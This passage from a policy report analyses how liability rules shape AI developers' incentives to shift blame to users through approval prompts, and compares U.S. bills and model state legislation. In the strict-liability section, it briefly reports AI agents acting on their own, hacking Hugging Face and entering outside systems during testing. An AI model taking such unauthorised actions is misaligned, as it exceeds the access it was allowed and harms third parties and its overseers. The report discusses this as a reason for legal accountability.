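For cars, the distance driven is often missing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their mileage. The senators want the regulator to require every company to report mileage, along with the number of cars, road type, driving conditions and the severity of each crash. Investigators would also need the details that Tesla withholds. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in federal records limited what the public could learn about three fatal crashes.

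An approval prompt would be easier to test. A developer could show it to a random half of users and compare everyone's losses after six months, including losses to people like the brother who never saw the prompt. The developer should look for losses in payment records or surveys, because users who blame themselves may not complain. It would also need to record how much time users spent on the prompts and whether they gave the agent less work. This experiment would measure h. To measure s, researchers would need to know who eventually paid for each loss, and confidential settlements usually hide that.

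Chatbot safeguards are harder to test because the worst outcomes are rare. If one user in 100,000 suffered serious harm each year, a trial would need roughly 35 million users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Withholding a promising safeguard from millions of teenagers would also be hard to justify. Companies could instead introduce it country by country and track more common events, such as conversations about suicide plans. For parental controls, they could publish how many teenagers' accounts are linked to a parent's, how many alerts the controls send and how many are false alarms.

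Researchers could also look for an AI equivalent of the 18-year cutoff. Suppose one state made users liable for an agent's mistakes and a neighbouring state didn't. If the developer sold the same version in both, researchers could compare losses to estimate how much care users add when they are liable.

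## Legal rules that would make blame relocation unprofitable

Developers move liability to users when doing so saves them money, and legislators can remove that saving. In the earlier example, error checking cost the developer $90 per 1,000 tasks. An approval prompt cost $5 to build and left $95 of harm, so it became cheaper for the developer once it moved about 11% of the liability to users. To make error checking the cheaper option again, a rule has to keep nearly all of the damages with the developer, or let liability move to users only when the prompt prevents a lot of harm.

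Several such rules appear in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would let people sue a developer in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It also counts financial injury as harm, so the brother in the bill-paying case could claim his $1,000, which most product liability law would deny him. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would leave stronger state laws in place and apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier.

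### Liability that terms of use can't remove

A non-waivable rule voids contract terms that cap what a developer owes or make someone else reimburse the developer. It mainly strengthens the developer's incentive to reduce the size of losses. Under a $240 cap, a spending limit that cut the woman's loss from $1,000 to $500 would save a liable developer nothing, because the developer would owe $240 either way. Without the cap, it would save the developer $500. The rule therefore encourages spending limits, delays before large payments, and payments that the user can reverse.

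The AI LEAD Act would void terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. Judges would have to decide whether $240 is a reasonable limit. The bill also doesn't clearly cover indemnities. If a clause makes the woman repay what the developer pays her brother, the developer still owes him the same amount, so it could argue that the clause doesn't limit its liability and is still valid.

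The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would void any term that waives or limits a claim under the act. It would also void any clause that makes others in the supply chain indemnify the developer of a frontier model (one of the most powerful AI models). States are not required to adopt the bill, and it covers only models capable of causing serious injury or disrupting critical infrastructure.

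Banning these terms can do harm when the customer is well informed. Suppose a large company's accounts department can spend $10 to prevent an agent from causing $40 of harm, while the developer would need to spend $30. The company could agree to bear the losses in return for a lower price, and the two could share the $20 saved. If the law voids the agreement, the developer spends the $30. *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to the US Senate from the research group LawAI, suggests a narrower rule that would limit only indemnities that protect powerful developers and leave developers free to indemnify their users.

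Neither version stops a jury from blaming a user who pressed "approve". The approval prompt in the example would still cost the developer $33.50, because it shifted liability by making the user appear to be at fault, not through a contract.

### Making one company pay for another

Arnold also favours joint and several liability, because victims rarely know which company in the supply chain caused their injury, whereas the companies can work that out among themselves.

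Joint and several liability removes most of the gain from putting a small company between the developer and the victims. In the earlier example, a developer cut its expected damages from $1 million to $300,000 by supplying an app company that had only $1 million. Under this rule, the victims of a $100 million accident would collect $1 million from the app company and the other $99 million from the developer. The developer's expected damages would be $990,000, so the arrangement would save it only $10,000. The developer would also have good reason to insist on the $20,000 precaution that the app company preferred to skip.

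Under joint and several liability, a company that was barely at fault can owe all the damages. If a court puts 5% of the fault for a $10 million loss on the developer and the other parties are bankrupt, the developer owes $10 million instead of $500,000. DuPont stopped supplying implant makers after a similar experience, even though it won its cases. Some states respond by applying the rule only to defendants above a certain share of fault, often half. But a threshold also gives developers a reason to get their share below it. If a prompt lowered a developer's share from 55% to 45%, the developer would save $5.5 million on the same loss.

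The AI LEAD Act uses the words "jointly and severally liable" but gives them an unusual meaning. Each party would pay only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which is close to several liability. In the running case, the brother would still be $200 short if the app company had gone out of business.

If a developer is insolvent or beyond a court's reach, the bill makes the deployer pay in its place. This would encourage app companies to choose suppliers with enough money to pay damages themselves. The drafters presumably had businesses in mind, but the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make a household user liable for a bankrupt developer's mistakes.

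The Future of Life Institute's bill comes closer to ordinary joint and several liability, but its definition of a deployer is just as broad. The woman's brother might be able to collect his whole $1,000 from her if her approval helped cause the loss. Excluding consumers from both definitions would solve the problem.

### Making the developer pay when nobody was careless

Under most negligence rules, victims bear the loss when everyone has taken reasonable care. Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, who study the economics of law, have proposed residual manufacturer liability for robots instead. A careless user pays for the harm, a careless victim bears their own loss, and the manufacturer pays whenever neither was careless, even if the product had no defect. (Hay and Spier gave a similar name to a different rule, under which the manufacturer pays whatever the user can't afford.)

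This gives both the user and the manufacturer a reason to take care. The user avoids liability by being careful, and the manufacturer can reduce what it pays only by making careful use safer. It has to pay even for accidents that no court could trace to a design flaw, so it gains from research and testing that nobody outside the company can see. It also has less reason to hand a difficult situation back to a careful user, because it pays for the mistakes that user makes despite taking care.

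Whether the prompt costs the developer less than error checking depends on what courts consider careless. If they treated every mistaken approval as negligence and so put 70% of the harm on users, the prompt would still cost the developer only $33.50. If they put just 10% on users, it would cost $90.50, slightly more than error checking. Anthropic's experiment supports leniency toward users, because only about 14% of professional testers rejected a dangerous command, and a court could hardly say that a reasonable household user would have caught it.

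A developer would have an incentive to make ordinary behaviour look careless. It could instruct users to phone every payee before every payment, knowing that nobody would, and then cite the instruction in court. Judges would have to ask whether users could realistically have followed it. The rule also makes manufacturers pay for accidents that no affordable design could have prevented, which raises the price of machines that may be safer than the people they replace.

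The CLAIM Act partly resembles this rule. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, Targeted News Service reported. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That could help people like the brother, who has no contract with anyone.

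### Defining a defect by who controls and knows the risk

Product liability law could also put each risk on the party that knows about and controls it. The developer would be liable for hidden risks, such as an agent's tendency to accept forged invoices. The user would be liable for obvious risks she could easily avoid, for instance by setting a spending limit that the app had clearly explained. She would normally be liable for misuse too, unless the developer could have foreseen and cheaply prevented it. As a system becomes more autonomous, the user controls less of what happens, so more liability would fall on the developer.

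Under this approach, a prompt would shift liability to users only to the extent that it gave them a real chance to prevent the harm. Suppose courts assign users a share of liability equal to the share of harm that the prompt typically prevents. The table compares the original prompt with a better one, which might show that a payee's bank details had changed.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Error checking | Weak prompt | Better prompt |
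|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Cost to society | $90 | $120 | $85 |
| Developer's cost if any approval moves 70% of liability | $90 | $33.50 | $23 |
| Developer's cost if liability moves in line with harm prevented | $90 | $95.25 | $41 |

The developer no longer gains from the weak prompt but still gains from the better one, which is also the best option for society. But the rule rewards mediocre prompts too much. A prompt that prevented 20% of the harm would cost the developer $69 and society $105, so the developer would prefer it to error checking, which would be better for society. Courts could avoid this by moving liability only if the prompt prevented enough harm to be worth the users' time.

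The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill comes close to this approach. Under the bill, courts would consider whether people had enough information, time and technical ability to step in. A control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions" doesn't by itself rule out a defect, so a developer couldn't win simply by showing that its agent had an approval button. Courts would also consider whether the developer tested its controls in realistic conditions. The developer would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and if the records are missing, the court may assume they would have helped the victim.

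These provisions govern whether the model is defective, not how much the user was at fault. A jury could agree that the button was useless and still reduce the woman's award because she pressed it, unless state law prohibited the reduction.

The AI LEAD Act relies on a more traditional test. For most design claims, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". This requirement favours claims about features that a jury can easily picture. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of a specific flaw, which would help claimants when the error lies somewhere inside a model.

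A test of control and knowledge would be expensive to apply because both sides would need experts on how ordinary users behave with the product, and an agent can change several times before the trial. Developers could also give users control that means little in practice, such as a setting that turns the payee check on or off. A court therefore has to ask whether the user understood the risk as well as whether she could have changed the setting.

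### Damages above the actual harm

If a developer escapes part of its liability, courts could charge it more for the rest. A developer that pays for only 30% of the harm would pay roughly the full amount if courts tripled its damages. The approval prompt would then cost it $90.50, just above the $90 for error checking.

Triple damages would also apply to a developer that chose error checking. It still pays for all of the remaining $60 of harm, so its cost would rise to $210. A multiplier that applies to everyone therefore makes the prompt even more attractive. The extra damages have to target the companies that escape liability, such as those that concealed harm or failed to keep logs. A court might also impose them if internal documents showed that a company had added a prompt to shift blame, but companies would soon learn not to write such documents.

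Extra damages suit extreme risks better. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, calls for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks. He had earlier proposed punitive damages in ordinary cases that reveal a risk of disaster. Chen and Hua's model supports a version of this proposal.

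Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network and the clean-up costs $1 million. One in 1,000 such break-ins would instead shut down hospitals and cause $5 billion of harm, but the developer has only $1 billion. The risk of disaster adds $5 million to the expected harm from each break-in, but only $1 million to the damages the developer can expect to pay. Adding $4 million to the award in each ordinary case would make up the difference.

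To set that figure, a court would have to estimate the chance of something that may never have happened. American constitutional law also limits punitive awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than about nine times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is four times the compensation, but a risk of $50 billion would require 49 times. Higher damages also give a developer more reason to hide an incident.

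### Strict liability for the most powerful models

In 2026, some AI agents caused harm that no user had asked for or approved. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Anthropic and Google have disclosed that their models entered outside systems during testing (LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*).

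When an agent acts on its own, its developer can't blame a user, but it may still owe nothing. Stanciuc notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in such an agent. He also quotes Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Negligence law may not solve this problem either. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

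Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the hacking law. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), their AI Agent Accountability Act would impose criminal and civil liability on operators who knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and on developers who knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. It was unclear at the start of October whether the bill had been introduced. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming", while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on the same day that the senators had introduced it.

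The threat of prison may worry executives more than damages would, and they can't insure against it. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, however much harm its agent did. The developer would also have a reason to argue that the operator was the reckless one. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, Roll Call reports.

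The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, another model bill for states, would make it unprofitable to shift blame for the worst harms. It covers events such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. All the frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, and no contract could change that. Independent app companies and users wouldn't be liable under the act, but other laws would still apply to them.

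An approval prompt would reduce the developer's liability for these harms only by preventing them. The bill also deals with two other ways of escaping liability. A subsidiary gets no exemption if the developer's managers control its work on frontier models. A developer that publishes its model's weights stays liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe caused by a copy. Arnold pointed out that if the law covered only stolen weights, a developer could avoid liability by publishing them, since public weights can't be stolen.

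Five years of liability for what strangers do with a model might stop some developers from publishing weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and transparency, 葉 reports. Developers could also keep shifting liability for everyday mistakes, because a loss such as $2,000 to a forged invoice falls far below the bill's threshold.

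### Paying more for a safety feature that fails

Strict liability for malfunctions could discourage developers from adding safeguards. American law imposes fully strict liability when a product departs from its intended design. For a conventional product, the design is a list of specifications. An airbag that inflates exactly when its sensors trigger it has not malfunctioned, even if the driver is hurt. AI developers often specify a goal instead, such as keeping a car from crashing or a chatbot from producing harmful content. Whenever a safeguard fails, the product has departed from what its developer intended, so a court could call every failure a malfunction.

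A developer that never added the safeguard would face only a design claim, which is harder to win than a malfunction claim. Suppose a chatbot without a filter causes $100 of harm, and courts make the developer pay for $20 of it. A $10 filter would reduce the harm to $40, but the developer would have to pay for all $40 because each filter failure counts as a malfunction. Adding the filter would raise the developer's total cost from $20 to $50, so it leaves the filter out, even though the filter would save society a net $50.

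Courts could instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning that it wasn't perfect. The developer then wouldn't be strictly liable just because a filter missed a few cases. This test seems right for safeguards, but it makes warnings more valuable to developers, who already have too much reason to prefer a cheap warning to a safer design. Only a warning that gives users information they can act on should change what they are entitled to expect.

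The problem comes from mixing strict and lenient rules. If the developer had to pay for all the harm in both cases, it would pay $100 without the filter and $50 with it, so it would add the filter. The objection therefore applies more to a broad reading of today's malfunction rule than to the catastrophic harm bill, which makes the developer pay whether or not it tried to install a safeguard.

### Innovation and the cost of litigation

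Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump administration on AI, would rely on courts but keep new legal duties to a minimum. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combines transparency about frontier systems with the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It would also set a three-year "national learning period" to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". His essay for Hyperdimensional went further and proposed shielding companies from tort claims if they divided risks by contract.

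There are good reasons for this caution. A jury sees the person a product hurt but not the many people it helped. A general-purpose model is used for so many things that its developer could face claims over medicine, banking and car repairs. Defending them costs money even when the developer wins, and a start-up may have to settle a weak claim that a large rival could fight. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues more broadly that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy.

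Suppose a free medical chatbot prevents $300 of harm by sending people to a doctor in time, and causes $100 of harm by giving bad advice. The developer earns $80 from it. If the developer has to pay the $100, it will withdraw the chatbot, and society will lose $200 of net benefit. A negligence rule would keep the chatbot available if the developer was careful, because the developer would not have to pay for the harm.

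This is a strong argument against making developers pay for every harm, especially where they earn little from the product, but a weaker one against rules that only stop them from shifting the cost to somebody else. If users were liable for that $100, many who knew it would stop using the chatbot, and those who didn't would be worse off than they expected. Rules such as non-waivable liability may even reduce litigation costs, because there is less to argue about when the contract can't change who pays.

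Some proposals would instead shift liability away from developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers from civil suits when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails, and it would lose the protection if it was reckless. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot", offered in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure.

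The disclosures could help professionals choose better tools, and fear of lawsuits wouldn't deter the developer from looking for faults. But once the developer had disclosed a fault, it would have little financial reason to fix it unless its customers noticed and cared. In De Chiara and colleagues' example, even a liable doctor stops checking once the AI is about 90% reliable, and the RISE Act would then leave nobody with a good reason to reduce the remaining errors. An injured patient, who didn't choose the tool, would depend on the doctor's insurance for compensation.

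Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules, Eastland reports. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable "for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Victims can use existing law today, and judges can adapt it to cases that no legislator foresaw. Ohm made a similar point about its flexibility while asking for strict liability.

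But existing law also makes many of these prompts and disclaimers worth adding. The White House's March 2026 policy framework could give developers more reason to add them. According to The Fulcrum, the White House said developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and it asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability. A developer with this protection would gain from writing narrow terms of use, so that more of what its customers do counts as misuse.

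### Harms too large for any company to pay

If a company has $1 billion and its model causes $100 billion of harm, the company pays at most 1% of it under any liability rule. Joint and several liability helps only if another company in the chain has money, and extra damages in smaller cases help only if the smaller cases come first. Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation has the advantage when injurers can't pay for all the harm they cause or often escape being sued. Liability has the advantage when companies know much more about their risks than regulators do. Advanced AI seems to fit both descriptions, which suggests using regulation and liability together.

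Arnold's statement recommends different rules depending on whether anyone can repair the harm. If a failure could spread through the financial system or escape its developer's control, Congress should impose duties before release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. If a company can contain the harm, the law should encourage it to detect and fix the problem quickly. The forged invoice is a harm of the second kind, for which liability works reasonably well.

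Some proposals in Congress combine the two approaches. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act relies on regulation. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner.

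Regulation can also favour features that seem protective but may not prevent harm. If an agency required an approval prompt before every payment, developers would add one and cite their compliance in court. The AI LEAD Act guards against this by letting courts find a product defective even if it met every safety rule. A product that broke a relevant rule would automatically count as defective. An agency could do better by requiring developers to test their prompts on real users and publish how much harm the prompts prevented. Courts would then have the evidence they need to decide how much liability a prompt should shift from the developer to the user.

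### The designs each rule discourages

| Rule | Designs it discourages | What could still pay | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable liability | Caps and indemnities in terms of use | Prompts that make the user look careless | AI LEAD Act; Future of Life Institute's product liability bill |
| Joint and several liability | Routing a risky product through a company that can't pay | Prompts that reduce a victim's own award, or keep the developer below a fault threshold | Future of Life Institute's product liability bill |
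| Residual manufacturer liability | Handing hard decisions to careful users | Instructions that ordinary users can't realistically follow | Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, in part |
| Defect based on control and knowledge | Routine prompts and vague warnings | Settings that give users control they don't understand | Future of Life Institute's product liability bill |
| Damages above actual harm | Automating tasks that carry a small chance of disaster | Moving liability to users, if the same multiplier applies to every developer | Weil's punitive damages |
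| Strict liability for frontier developers | Publishing dangerous weights, or using a subsidiary to avoid claims | Moving liability for harm below the catastrophic threshold | Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill |
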